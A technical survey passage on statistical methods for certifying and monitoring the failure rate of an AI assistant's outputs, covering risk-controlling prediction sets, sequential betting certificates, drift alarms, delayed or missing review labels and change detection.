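Let $\beta$ be a number from 0 to 1 that sets how cautious the system is. A filter releases an answer only if its harm score is at most $1-\beta$. A system that reads brain scans can also use $\beta$, by listing the most probable diagnoses until their total probability reaches $\beta$. Let $L(\beta)$ be the loss from one output and $R(\beta)$ its expected value. For the filter, the loss is 1 if a failing answer reaches the user and 0 otherwise. For the scans, it is the harm from leaving the true diagnosis off the list.

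If $\hat\beta$ is a setting chosen from labelled data, the set of answers or diagnoses it allows is a *risk-controlling prediction set* when

$$P\bigl(R(\hat\beta)\le\theta\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha .$$

The definition comes from *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, where missing a stroke has a loss of 100 and missing a normal scan has a loss of 0.1. The guarantee covers the average loss over all patients, so the limit needs to be chosen carefully. An average loss of 0.5 would allow one missed stroke in every 200 patients. If 2% of patients have had a stroke, a quarter of all strokes could be missed.

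The method assumes that more caution never increases the risk, and that full caution brings it to zero. Both assumptions hold in these examples. Tightening the filter can't release a failing answer it had blocked, and adding a diagnosis to the list can't remove the correct one.

The operator runs the original procedure once, before launch. The operator computes an upper confidence bound on the risk at every setting, then picks the least cautious setting where that bound and the bounds at all more cautious settings are below $\theta$.

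### Relaxing the filter one step at a time

Xu and colleagues turned this into a procedure that runs during deployment. On a fixed list of settings, it works as follows:

1. Start fully cautious, and give every setting its own wealth of 1.
2. When an output arrives, flip the review coin, using a probability that depends only on the output and past data.
3. If a reviewer labels the output, work out its loss under every setting, and update each setting's wealth against the hypothesis that its risk is at least $\theta$. The weighted, judge-corrected wealth from earlier sections works here too.
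4. Move to the next, less cautious setting once its wealth has reached $1/\alpha$. Repeat until a setting has not passed.

One label serves every setting, because a reviewer who knows that an answer is bad also knows which filters would have blocked it.

Suppose the operator of the assistant wants failing answers to reach users in at most 3% of conversations. The assistant fails in 3.9% of conversations, so the filter has to block some answers. The judge still flags 10% of conversations, but it now grades the flags as mild (5% of conversations, of which 14% fail), moderate (3%, of which 30% fail) or severe (2%, of which 70% fail). The table shows how many uniformly sampled reviews are needed to certify each setting at the best fixed bet's average growth rate.

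| Answers the filter releases | Conversations blocked | Risk | Reviews to a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Unflagged | 10% | 0.9% | about 290 |
| Unflagged and mild | 5% | 1.6% | about 740 |
| All but severe | 2% | 2.5% | about 6,590 |
| All | 0% | 3.9% | no valid certificate exists |

At 100 reviews a day, the assistant would answer no conversations for the first three days, then 90% of them, and 95% from the eighth day. The next increase would take over two months, because a risk of 2.5% is hard to distinguish from 3%.

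The proof that the filter stays safe needs only one application of Ville's inequality. Let $b$ be the first unsafe setting on the list, i.e. the most cautious one with $R(b)>\theta$. The filter can't use $b$, or any setting after it, until the wealth for $b$ has reached $1/\alpha$. Since the hypothesis that $R(b)\ge\theta$ is true,

$$P(\text{the filter ever uses an unsafe setting})\le P\bigl(W_t(b)\ge 1/\alpha\text{ for some }t\bigr)\le\alpha .$$

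This is why the number of settings doesn't matter. A list of 1,000 settings may contain hundreds of unsafe ones, and the wealth of any of them could reach 20 by luck, but this has no effect unless the wealth of $b$ also reaches 20. An operator who jumped to any setting whose own wealth had reached 20 would lose this protection, because each unsafe setting could then cause an error by itself.

### What the experiments found

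Xu and colleagues tested the procedure with a risk limit of 10%, an error level of 5% and a review budget of 30%. They compared four review policies:

- "All" labels every output.
- "Oblivious" labels a random 30%.
- "Pretrain" uses an existing model to predict each loss, and reviews outputs in proportion to the standard deviation that the model implies.
- "Learned" starts from the same model but keeps correcting both estimates with new labels.

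In the simulation, each output has a probability $X$ of being good, drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and the filter releases it if $X\ge\beta$. The risk is therefore

$$R(\beta)=\int_\beta^1(1-x)\,dx=\frac{(1-\beta)^2}{2},$$

which equals 10% at $\beta^*=1-\sqrt{0.2}\approx0.5528$. The paper prints 0.5578, apparently a misprint. The risk at that value is 9.8%, so the slip is on the cautious side and doesn't affect the guarantee.

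Each of the 100 trials ran until it had used 2,500 labels. At every number of labels, the "pretrain" and "learned" policies reached less cautious settings on average than the other two. For all four policies, fewer than 5% of trials had an unsafe filter at any point.

The results were similar on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where each trial used 3,000 labels. The system listed probable classes and made an error when the list omitted the true class. The best possible setting was 0.8349. "Pretrain" and "learned" again did best, with almost identical results, so correcting the classifier's own probabilities added little.

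The two better policies both predict losses and choose which outputs to review. The experiments don't separate these effects, but we can calculate them for the simulation. At $\beta=0.575$, perfect predictions reduce the variance by about 20% under uniform review, and the optimal review rule reduces it by another 56%. Nearly all of the second reduction comes from not reviewing blocked outputs. Their loss at this setting is zero whatever the label would be, so the "all" policy uses more than half its labels on outputs whose loss is already known.

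Xu and colleagues design the review rule for the setting currently in use, so reviewers see blocked outputs only at the required minimum probability. But those outputs matter for the next setting. If the minimum is tiny, the bets must be small, which delays the move to that setting. An operator would do better to design the rule for the next setting on the list.

### A formula instead of many bets

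Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, give the same kind of guarantee without running a wealth for each setting. After $n$ labels, the operator picks the least cautious setting whose observed risk is at most $\theta-\gamma_n$. For 0–1 losses and a limit of at most one half, the safety margin is

$$\gamma_n=1.44\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}\left[2\log\left(\log_2\frac nm+1\right)+\log\frac{\pi^2}{6\alpha}\right]},\qquad n\ge m,$$

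where $m$ is the number of labels after which the operator first wants to relax the filter. The margin shrinks at the rate of the law of the iterated logarithm. Hultberg and colleagues prove that if a margin fixed in advance shrinks any faster, the risk will almost surely exceed the limit at some point. This rules out the usual margins for a single sample size. The standard conformal threshold is weaker still, since it controls the risk only on average over possible calibration samples. With 500 labels and a 10% limit, it has a 48% chance of being unsafe.

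The formula is convenient but requires some extra labels. With the limit and the error level both at 5%, the filter can't release anything until there are 138 labels, compared with 59 clean reviews for the largest bet. In Xu and colleagues' simulation, the formula would typically reach a setting of about 0.608 after 2,500 labels, while the best fixed bet would reach 0.586 if every output were labelled. An operator willing to wait for all 2,500 labels before relaxing the filter can set $m=2{,}500$ and reach about 0.590. Since nobody knows the best bet in advance, the formula is more competitive than the gap between 0.608 and 0.586 suggests.

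Every output in the calibration sample needs a label, and the formula doesn't use a judge's predictions. The assistant's operator could apply it to the 100 random reviews a day, but could not change the review rule based on past labels. In Hultberg and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, with the limit and error level both at 10%, slightly more labels made the lists as short as those from a method valid at only one sample size.

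### Using unlabelled outputs before launch

*Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Einbinder, Ringel and Romano, 2024) addresses a different case, in which the operator has a few labels and many unlabelled outputs, and wants to choose a setting once. The method uses a model to fill in the missing labels. Its guarantee holds for a single choice of setting, so an operator who recalibrated every day would accumulate errors.

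In their ImageNet test, the list of classes could miss the true class at most 15% of the time, with an error level of 10%. With 130 labels and no other data, a setting passes only if it misses at most 13 of the 130, an observed rate of 10%. The filled-in labels were about 81% accurate. Einbinder and colleagues compared three ways to use them:

- A bound based on the normal approximation gave shorter lists, but with 130 labels it broke the 15% limit in 18% of trials instead of 10%.
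- A betting bound kept its guarantee but was very cautious with few labels. It tended to do best as the number of labels grew.
- A bound designed for 0–1 losses kept its guarantee and worked best with few labels.

Treating the filled-in labels as real ones made the lists too short and broke the guarantee.

The third bound counts the failures that the model predicts and adds those it misses, but doesn't subtract false alarms. In symbols, with $g$ for the predicted loss,

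$$R\le E[g]+E[\max(L-g,0)] .$$

This loses nothing on ImageNet, because the model's top-ranked class is on the list whenever the true class is. It would work badly for the assistant. If the judge counts every flag as a failure, releasing the mild flags adds 5 percentage points to the bound, bringing it to 5.9%. The filter could then never release them under a 3% limit, even though the true risk is 1.6%.

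In a second test, a language model read film reviews and could stop early on each one once it was confident whether the review was positive. With 300 labels, the 0–1 bound let the model stop earlier than labels alone did at most of the points tested, while the betting bound never let it stop early. With 4,000 labels, the betting bound did better than labels alone, and the 0–1 bound lost its advantage.

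### When the data drift after the filter relaxes

Timans and colleagues point out that this procedure never removes a setting from the certified set. A certificate can therefore go out of date when the risk changes. Suppose the procedure has relaxed the assistant's filter to release unflagged and mildly flagged answers, with a risk of 1.6%. An update then raises the failure rate of unflagged conversations from 1% to 5%. The risk becomes 4.5% + 0.7% = 5.2%, but the setting stays certified.

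Going back one step wouldn't help, because the unflagged answers alone now bring the risk to 4.5%. The new failures are in answers that the judge rates as safe, so among the five settings in the table, only blocking everything meets the limit. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) responds to a drift alarm by switching to the stricter of two thresholds, one certified on ordinary data and the other on examples of shifted data. This can only make the system stricter, but it restores safety only if the new problem resembles the examples.

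*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) describes the same weakness in power-grid software that skips detailed checks of possible equipment failures with low risk scores. A threshold certified on historical data stopped being safe as the load on the grid changed. Controlling the grid also changes its conditions, which makes it hard to predict how new data will differ from the old. The paper proposes auditing a fresh sample from current conditions. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) similarly bounds the risk over a recent window from a small random sample of labels, and uses that bound to decide when the system should hand cases over.

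Timans and colleagues run a separate alarm for every setting and discard a setting when its alarm goes off. Each alarm has its own false-alarm guarantee, but this doesn't cover an operator who keeps choosing among the remaining settings. A single alarm of the kind described earlier avoids this problem if it uses the live losses, i.e. each reviewed output's loss under the setting in use at the time. The operator can change the setting as often as they like, provided they fix it before seeing the label. With uniform review, this alarm would take about 440 reviews in the example, or between four and five days, at the best bet's average growth rate.

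### When more caution raises the failure rate

The 3% limit applies to failing answers as a share of all conversations, including those the filter blocks. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for AI agents that operate phones, similarly limits the share of proposed actions that are both harmful and executed. The paper presents a 1% limit as ensuring that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. But if the safeguard blocks 90% of proposed actions, up to 10% of executed actions could be harmful.

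An operator may prefer to limit the failure rate among *released* answers to some level $\theta$. In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) expresses this as a limit on the average loss over all answers, where a released failure has a loss of 1, a released good answer 0, and a blocked answer $\theta$. Releasing a blocked answer changes its loss from $\theta$ to either 1 or 0, so relaxing the filter can raise or lower the average loss.

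For example, suppose 1% of conversations are about a registration deadline, and the judge gives these its lowest harm scores. Of these, 20% fail because the judge learned an old date. The failure rate across all unflagged conversations is still 1%. A filter that released only the answers with the lowest scores would have a 20% failure rate among released answers, and relaxing it to release all unflagged answers would reduce that rate to 1%.

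Standard conformal risk control can fail arbitrarily badly with non-monotone losses. Angelopoulos shows that its error depends on how far the chosen threshold moves when one labelled example is removed. In an ImageNet test with 1,000 labels and a 90% accuracy target, the correction for this error was only 0.6 percentage points, and accuracy without it was just below 90%. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples, and the estimated correction does not yet have a guarantee. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also bounds how far the risk can exceed its target.

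Testing settings in a fixed order gives a stronger result. Einbinder and colleagues prove that the original one-time procedure is valid even if the risk rises and falls along the list. They note that Xu and colleagues assume the risk falls steadily, but the proof given earlier doesn't use that assumption when the list is fixed, and the first unsafe setting still blocks every setting after it.

The drawback is that the filter can get stuck at an early setting. In the deadline example, if the first setting releases only the deadline answers, it will probably never pass, and the assistant will answer nobody. The operator should start with settings that are likely to be safe, and must fix the order before seeing the labels. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) tests settings from strict to lax but skips those that would release fewer than 20 of the calibration answers.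 This rule depends only on the scores, so it doesn't weaken the guarantee.

### When nobody reviews blocked outputs

Many operators would review only the answers that users saw. Suppose the filter releases only unflagged answers, with a risk of 0.9%. If it also released mildly flagged answers, which make up 5% of conversations, the risk could be anything from 0.9% to 5.9%. The operator can't certify that this looser setting meets a 3% limit, so the filter will keep blocking mildly flagged answers even if an update has fixed them all.

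The result is worse if the software records a loss of zero for unreviewed outputs. The risk then appears to be 0.9% at every setting, so the filter loosens until it releases everything, which has a true risk of 3.9%.

*PinSieve* (2026), a system for sorting content by quality, has the opposite gap in its labels. People label most items that the system escalates, but only a random sample of those it passes automatically. The team uses importance weighting, which weights each audited item by the inverse of its logged audit probability, but caps extreme weights. The cap reduces noise but adds bias. With a cap of 50, a missed failure that had a 0.56% chance of audit would count as 50 failures instead of about 180, so misses would look rarer than they are.

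The assistant's operator could still relax the filter without reviewing blocked drafts, by releasing a few more conversations at a time. If the current risk is below 2%, releasing another 1% of conversations is safe even if they all fail. Certifying that the risk is below 2% takes about 770 reviews, and reviewers can then check the newly released conversations. But if reviewers also see a random sample of blocked drafts, about 740 reviews are enough to release all the mildly flagged conversations, five times as many as in the 1% step.

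In some settings, a case can be reviewed only if the system lets it through. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of a court, which learns whether a defendant would reoffend before trial only if a judge releases that defendant. In *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024) study a similar gap in search, where a user can confirm the right document only if it is among the results.

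If the assistant's failures showed up only after users acted on its answers, the operator could get direct evidence only by letting some flagged cases through at random. Releasing a random 2% of the mild flags would add ten conversations a day and, on average, 1.4 failures. Each of those failures would count as 50, because only one in 50 mild flags is released. Whether that is acceptable depends on how a failure would affect the user.

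## Labels that arrive late or never arrive

So far, almost every guarantee has assumed that a label arrives as soon as the software selects a conversation for review. In practice, a reviewer may need a week to check a medical answer, and some labels never come back. The harm this does depends on why a label is late or missing:

- With a *fixed delay*, every label takes equally long. For example, reviewers may check after exactly one week whether an answer is still correct.
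- With a *random delay unrelated to the outcome*, the time varies because of staffing or holidays, and failures take no longer on average than good outputs.
- With an *outcome-dependent delay*, failures come back sooner or later than good outputs.
- Labels can also be *missing for unknown reasons*. Users complain about some failures and ignore others, and a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan.

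### When failures are confirmed first

Suppose the assistant fails in 4% of conversations, so the 100 conversations sent for review each day include 4 failures and 96 good ones. A reviewer can confirm a failure the same day by finding one wrong statement. To pass a conversation, the reviewer has to check everything in it, so half of the good ones come back the same day and the other half take ten days.

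| End of day | Failures returned | Good conversations returned | Failure rate among returned labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 48 | 7.7% |
| 10 | 40 | 480 | 7.7% |
| 20 | 80 | 1,440 | 5.3% |
| 30 | 120 | 2,400 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 400 | 9,120 | 4.2% |

The observed rate stays above the 5% limit for more than three weeks, although the true rate never exceeds it. An alarm that treated the returned labels as a fair sample would go off on about the ninth day if its betting wealth grew at the best bet's average rate.

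The error is more dangerous when failures take longer to confirm than good conversations. Suppose the true failure rate is 6%, half of the failures take ten days to confirm, and all other labels return on the same day. Out of 100 conversations a day, reviewers at first return 3 failures and 94 good conversations, a failure rate of 3.1%. An operator who bet on these labels would typically get a false certificate after a week.

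### How delay breaks the proof

The proof for the betting wealth requires each bet to be fair given everything known when the bettor places it. When labels arrive immediately, the bettor knows nothing about a conversation's label at that point, but with a delay, information about the label can leak out before the label arrives.

A label's arrival time can indicate how likely it is to show a failure. In the table's example, a label that arrives on the first day has a 7.7% chance of showing a failure, while one that takes ten days is certain to be good. Betting that a first-day label will show a failure is therefore favourable, even though the assistant's failure risk is only 4%.

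Labels for some answers can also leak information about answers still awaiting labels, even if the delay is always the same. Suppose reviewers check answers about a law one week later, and each week there is a 4% chance that a court overturns the law and makes all of the previous week's answers wrong. Each answer had a 4% chance of failing when the assistant gave it, which is within the limit. But once reviewers mark Monday's answers wrong, a bettor knows that Tuesday's will be marked wrong too, and can bet heavily on it. The first such ruling would set off a false alarm, and there is an 88% chance of at least one ruling in a year.

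### Betting in order of arrival

If neither kind of leak is present, the operator can simply bet on labels as they arrive. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* proves this for an alarm on a single, unchanged version of a system. The procedure is as follows:

1. Wait for the next batch of labels, such as all those that return today.
2. Before opening the batch, fix one bet $\lambda$ using only labels from earlier batches.
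3. Multiply the wealth by $1+\lambda(L-\tau)$ for each label in the batch, using the same $\lambda$ throughout.

The operator must keep the bet fixed throughout a batch. If the review software lists failures first, for example, an operator who raised the bet after seeing a few of them could profit from the order of the list.

The proof assumes that the losses are independent of each other and that the whole schedule of delays is independent of all the losses. The court example violates the first assumption, and reviewers who confirm failures faster violate the second. If both assumptions hold, the only drawback of delayed labels is the wait.

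*Certified Adaptive Refresh* tested seven patterns of label delay in simulations, including fixed delays of up to 100 queries and random delays averaging about 25. The false-alarm rate was between 1.9% and 2.2% in every pattern, below the permitted 5%. When the failure rate rose four percentage points above the limit, the alarm detected the rise in about 95% of the runs that had not already raised an alarm. A fixed delay postponed detection by exactly the length of the delay. The delays never depended on whether an output was a failure, so the simulations did not test cases where labels for failures and good outputs take different amounts of time to arrive.

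### Separate streams for a fixed delay

Li and Zhu (2026), in *Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection*, deal with labels that share a cause. They study forecasts made several steps ahead, where new forecasts begin before the outcomes of earlier ones are known. If the delay is $h$ steps, they split the forecasts into $h$ interleaved streams, so each outcome is known before the next forecast in its stream.

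With a delay of seven days, the assistant's operator could use one stream for each day of the week:

1. Treat the average loss of each day's reviewed conversations as a single loss.
2. Put all Mondays in one stream, all Tuesdays in another, and so on. Last Monday's labels are then available before this Monday's conversations begin.
3. Compute a separate confidence sequence for each stream, with a seventh of the permitted error.
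4. Average the seven bounds to get a bound on the risk across all days whose labels have arrived.

A court ruling can still make a week of answers wrong, but each stream now includes only one of those bad days. Within a stream, the operator can't use Monday's failures to bet on Tuesday's answers.

With this protection, the operator needs at least seven times as much data for the same precision. Each stream has only a seventh of the data, so its interval is about $\sqrt7\approx2.6$ times as wide, and averaging the bounds doesn't narrow the result. If pending labels don't share causes, the operator doesn't need the extra data.

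The method also requires a known delay, or at least a known maximum delay. The operator can safely treat labels that return early as if they had taken the full seven days, because doing so ignores when they actually arrived.

### Counting pending labels as failures

When the delay may depend on the outcome, the operator can assume the worst about each pending label. Each factor of a certificate's wealth, $1+\lambda_i(\theta-L_i)$, falls as the loss $L_i$ rises. If the software enters a loss of 1 for every pending label, the wealth is no higher than it would be with the same bets and all the labels in hand, so it is an e-process. For an alarm, the software should enter a loss of 0 instead.

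The software must fix each bet when it selects the conversation, using only labels that have returned by then. Then neither the length of a delay nor its relation to the outcome matters, and a label that never arrives keeps its worst-case value. The losses must still be fair given all earlier conversations' labels, including pending ones, so this method doesn't solve the problem of shared causes.

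In the example where failures return first, the alarm would correctly count the pending conversations as good. It would register 4 failures per 100 reviews from the first day, so the delay would not set it off. But a certificate would count the 480 labels pending at the end of day 30 as failures, which would raise the apparent failure rate from 4% to 20%. That rate would not fall to 5% until day 480.

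Even a flawless assistant takes much longer to certify if many labels are always pending. With 5 pending at any time, the best fixed bet needs about 250 reviews instead of 59. With 100 pending, the result of a one-day delay in the running example, it needs about 2,500.

Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, apply the same idea to confidence intervals. They compare versions of a service, such as chatbots with different prompts, using an automated judge for every case and human reviews for some. Suppose there are $N$ conversations, each with a review probability of at least $q$, and $P$ selected reviews are still pending. Leaving the pending corrections out of the estimate can change it by at most

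$$\frac{P}{qN},$$

because each correction is at most $1/q$ in size. They add this amount to the usual half-width of the interval, and the result holds at all times without any assumption about the delays. In the running example, $qN$ is the expected number of reviews. With 480 labels pending after 3,000 reviews, the interval extends another 16 percentage points in each direction.

If the number of pending labels stays bounded, the extra width they add to the interval shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, faster than the rest of the interval. It therefore matters little in the long run, but it can easily dominate when the limit is only 5%.

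Ao and colleagues tested the method on real language models in 60 trials, with either no delay or one of three patterns of random delay. The method always chose the better model, and the intervals held throughout at least 95% of trials, against a target of 90%. Delays pushed back the median decision by at most three rounds. However, one model was right every time and the other only about 7% of the time, so the test gives little evidence about close decisions.

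### Waiting for complete records

The operator can often avoid most of this extra width by waiting. At the end of day 40 in the example, every label from the first 30 days has returned, so their average is a fair estimate of the true 4%. The operator gives up the latest ten days of data but doesn't have to guess any pending labels.

In a November 2026 revision of their paper, Ao and colleagues use a form of this rule that needs no maximum delay. The software lists conversations in order of submission and uses only those before the first one whose review is pending. A confidence sequence holds for every such list simultaneously, so the interval is valid whichever list the delays produce, even if the delays depend on the outcomes.

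The calculation must follow the order of submission. If the software has to wait for the label of conversation 49, the label of conversation 50 may already be available when it calculates the bet on conversation 50. The formula for that bet must therefore be fixed in advance and use only the labels of the first 49 conversations.

A single lost label would permanently stop the list from growing. To prevent this, the operator can set a deadline, such as 14 days, and count any label that misses it as a failure when seeking a certificate. If 1% of labels go missing regardless of the outcome, a true failure rate of 2.5% will look like about 3.5%. Certifying it then takes about 1,100 reviews at the best bet's average growth rate, compared with 375 if every label arrived.

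Ao and colleagues tested this rule with a simulated review queue. Four versions of a service had success rates between 50% and 70%, and reviewers took five times as long to confirm a failure as a success. The goal was to find a version within five percentage points of the best before 20,000 submissions. The table shows how many of 200 runs reached a decision.

| Submissions per unit of time | Reviewers | 40% reviewed | 70% reviewed | All reviewed |
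|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 183 | 199 | 133 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 183 | 200 | 200 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 165 | 16 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 2 | 183 | 200 | 169 |

Every decision was correct, but requesting more reviews often made a decision less likely. With one reviewer and the higher rate of submissions, reviewing everything would take almost three times the available time. These runs all ended without a decision, with about 13,000 reviews still pending. A team that can review 100 conversations a day should therefore not select 150 to try to learn faster, because the delays would grow every day.

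Ao and colleagues also prove, in the earlier version, that if no review takes longer than some maximum, a decision comes at most that much later than it would with immediate labels. This holds only if the operator recomputes the interval for earlier dates as their labels arrive. The interval for the current date always includes the newest pending reviews, so it may still be too wide for a decision.

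### Controlling the long-run error rate instead

Online conformal methods adjust a threshold after every label so that the error rate approaches a target in the long run. They can handle changing data and late labels more easily than the methods above, but their guarantee is weaker. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) describes a well-known version by Gibbs and Candès, which enlarges or shrinks its sets of answers depending on whether recent sets contained the correct answer.

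A simple version for the assistant's filter would release an answer if its harm score is at most a cutoff $c_t$, and then update the cutoff by

$$c_{t+1}=c_t+\gamma\,(0.05-E_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is a step size and $E_t$ is 1 if the filter released a failing answer and 0 otherwise. Adding up the updates over $T$ conversations gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}E_t = 0.05\,T+\frac{c_1-c_{T+1}}{\gamma}.$$

The cutoff can't fall much below zero, because below zero the filter blocks everything and the cutoff rises again. The number of released failures can therefore exceed 5% of all conversations by at most a fixed amount, so their long-run rate is at most 5%. This holds for any stream of conversations, with no assumption about probabilities.

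However, suppose that every answer fails and has a harm score of 0.5, and that the cutoff starts at 0.5. The filter releases the first answer, and the cutoff falls by $0.95\gamma$. The cutoff then rises by $0.05\gamma$ for each blocked answer, so after 19 of them it is back at 0.5 and the filter releases another failure. This cycle repeats forever, so exactly 5% of conversations end in a released failure. That meets the target, but every answer that users see is a failure.

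The step-by-step filter of Xu and colleagues would never release an answer on this stream, because every label would be evidence against releasing one. The filter's guarantee limits the probability of ever using an unsafe setting to 5%, whereas the online method is certain to use an unsafe setting once in every 20 conversations.

Delays make the bursts of failures longer. If each label arrives a day late and the assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day, the filter releases about 10,000 failures in a row before the first label can lower the cutoff. It then blocks everything for about 20 days, so the long-run rate is still 5%.

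The theory shows the same pattern. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) allows labels to arrive up to $D$ rounds late, and terms in its error guarantee that depend on the step size become $D$ times as large. It discards any label that arrives later than that. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), in which the software chooses when to request a label, handles delays of up to $n$ rounds by running $n$ interleaved copies of its algorithm. Its bound on regret against the best fixed choice grows like $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ rounds. With $n$ copies that each handle $T/n$ rounds, the total grows like

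$$n\left(\frac Tn\right)^{2/3}=n^{1/3}\,T^{2/3},$$

so a delay of eight rounds doubles the bound.

A late label may also be out of date. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* points out that a late label's value depends on whether it is still informative for the current prediction. After an update to the assistant, labels from the previous week may move the cutoff in the wrong direction.

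An online method can also hide a problem from someone who watches only its error rate. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* tested one on a language model answering multiple-choice questions, with a target of omitting the correct answer 10% of the time. When the questions shifted to philosophy, the online method omitted it only 10.7% of the time, but its answer sets contained nearly nine of the ten options. With a fixed threshold, the sets were smaller and omitted the correct answer 48.6% of the time, and the alarm went off. An operator can use the online method to adjust the threshold and also run the alarm on a fixed threshold.

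### Labels missing for unknown reasons

Labels that never arrive for unknown reasons leave the same gap as conversations that nobody can review. Suppose a share $u$ of the selected conversations never get a label, and a share $r$ of the others fail. Depending on how many of the unlabelled conversations fail, the risk can be anywhere in the range

$$(1-u)\,r\;\le\;R\;\le\;(1-u)\,r+u .$$

If 10 of the 100 daily labels go missing and 3% of the rest are failures, the risk is between 2.7% and 12.7%. Because a 5% limit falls within that range, the operator can neither certify that the limit is met nor raise an alarm, even after years of reviews.

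Complaints alone leave an even wider range of possible failure rates. If users make genuine complaints about 1% of conversations, the failure rate is at least 1% but could be far higher. If complaints then double, the assistant may be failing more often, or more users may have noticed the complaint button.

A small random follow-up can narrow the range considerably. Each day, the operator could pick one of the ten missing labels at random and make a special effort to get it, such as paying an outside expert. That label represents ten missing ones, so it counts ten times as much as an ordinary review. This removes the bias regardless of why the labels went missing.

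The higher weight slows certification. A 1% chance of review and a 10% chance of follow-up give a combined review probability of 0.1%, so certifying a flawless assistant takes about six days instead of 14 hours. But if the operator counted all missing labels as failures, the apparent failure rate would be at least 10%, and the assistant could never be certified.

Following up on rejected loan applicants costs more, because the bank learns whether they would default only by lending to them. Suppose a bank approves 60% of 10,000 applicants, and 3% of those borrowers default. If it had approved everyone, the default rate could have been anywhere from 1.8% to 41.8%. Now suppose the bank also lends to a random 2% of the 4,000 rejected applicants, and 20 of these 80 borrowers default. An ordinary 95% interval for the default rate among rejected applicants is then about 16% to 36%. Ignoring the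 much smaller uncertainty about approved applicants, this puts the overall rate between about 8% and 16%. The extra loans narrow the range from 40 percentage points to about 8, but the bank bears the losses on the 20 defaults.

Some labels will still be missing after a follow-up, for example because users permanently deleted the conversations. For a certificate, the operator has to count the unlabeled cases as failures, like the confidential conversations in the earlier example.

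## How quickly a rise in failures can be detected

Late labels postpone an alarm, but even when labels arrive immediately, the operator needs time to collect enough of them. The *detection delay* is the number of outputs from when the risk rises above the limit until the alarm. It varies with chance and with what happened before the rise, so researchers usually study its average in the worst case. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) gives two definitions of this worst case. Both assume the rise comes at the worst possible time, and the stricter one also assumes the worst possible data before it.

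### Two ways to limit false alarms

The alarms described earlier limit the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm, usually to 5%, which is demanding for a monitor that may run for years. A common alternative is to require a long average time to a false alarm, which statisticians call the average run length. But a monitor with a long average can still be likely to raise a false alarm early. For example, if a monitor has a 90% chance of raising a false alarm on the first day and otherwise raises one after 10,000 days, its average is about 1,000 days.

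A *finite-window* guarantee rules out such a monitor. For some large number $A$ and every number of reviews $m$, it requires

$$P(\text{false alarm within the first } m \text{ reviews})\le \frac mA .$$

With $A=10^6$ and 100 reviews a day, the chance of a false alarm is at most 3.65% in the first year and at most about 18% in the first five years.

### Restarting the bets

A single bettor is slow to notice a change, because the wealth shrinks while the system is safe and must first recover. Shin and colleagues solve this by letting a new bettor with one unit of money join before every review. Whenever the rise comes, someone has just joined and has lost nothing yet. If $G_t=1+\lambda(L_t-\tau)$ is the usual factor for an alarm, the bettors' total wealth starts at $S_0=0$ and follows

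$$S_t=G_t\,(S_{t-1}+1).$$

If the risk never exceeds $\tau$, no bet is favourable, so on average the bettors together hold at most what they brought in. Shin and colleagues call a non-negative process an *e-detector* if it has this property for every rule $T$ for when to stop:

$$E[S_T]\le E[T].$$

The operator raises an alarm at the review $T$ when the total $S_T$ reaches $A$. Then $A\le E[S_T]\le E[T]$, so the average time to a false alarm is at least $A$ reviews.

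Yanze Cao derives the finite-window guarantee in much the same way in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*. If monitoring stops at the alarm or after $m$ reviews, whichever comes first, the bettors have brought in at most $m$ units by then. They hold at least $A$ if there was an alarm, so the probability of an alarm is at most $m/A$.

The total $S_t$ is a version of the classical Shiryaev–Roberts statistic. The equally classical CUSUM statistic follows only the richest bettor:

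$$U_t=G_t\,\max(U_{t-1},1).$$

This is never larger than the total, so it has the same guarantees at the same threshold but never raises an alarm sooner. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend the total when the operator knows little about the data before the change.

When people review only a few outputs, however, the total can reach the alarm threshold just by counting conversations. If the software updates it after every conversation, with $G_t=1$ for those that nobody reviews, each unreviewed conversation adds one unit. At 10,000 conversations a day, the total would reach a million after 100 days without a single label. In Cao's simulations with no rise in risk and a threshold of 10,000, the total raised an alarm in all 500 runs within 205,000 steps, while the richest bettor did so in at most three. This is consistent with the guarantee, which is only that a false alarm takes at least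 10,000 steps on average. But under uniform review, the operator should update the total only when a label arrives. With a threshold of a million, a false alarm then takes an average of at least a million reviews, or 27 years.

The method needs few assumptions about the data. Shin and colleagues applied it to the points difference in each of the Cleveland Cavaliers' games. The basketball team had been losing by more than a point on average. They assumed only that no game would end with a difference of more than 80 points, and set the method so that a false alarm would take at least 1,000 games on average. It raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

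### A rise from 5% to 10%

Suppose the assistant's limit is 5%, the alarm threshold is $10^6$, and an update raises the risk to 10%. The best bet is $\lambda=0.05/(0.05\times0.95)$, or about 1.05. A failure then doubles a bettor's wealth, and a clean review reduces it by about 5%. The average growth of log wealth per label is

$$h=0.10\log\frac{0.10}{0.05}+0.90\log\frac{0.90}{0.95}\approx 0.0207,$$

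so the wealth reaches the threshold after about $\log(10^6)/h\approx670$ labels. At a constant review rate of 1%, that takes 67,000 conversations, or nearly a week, and 6,700 of those conversations fail.

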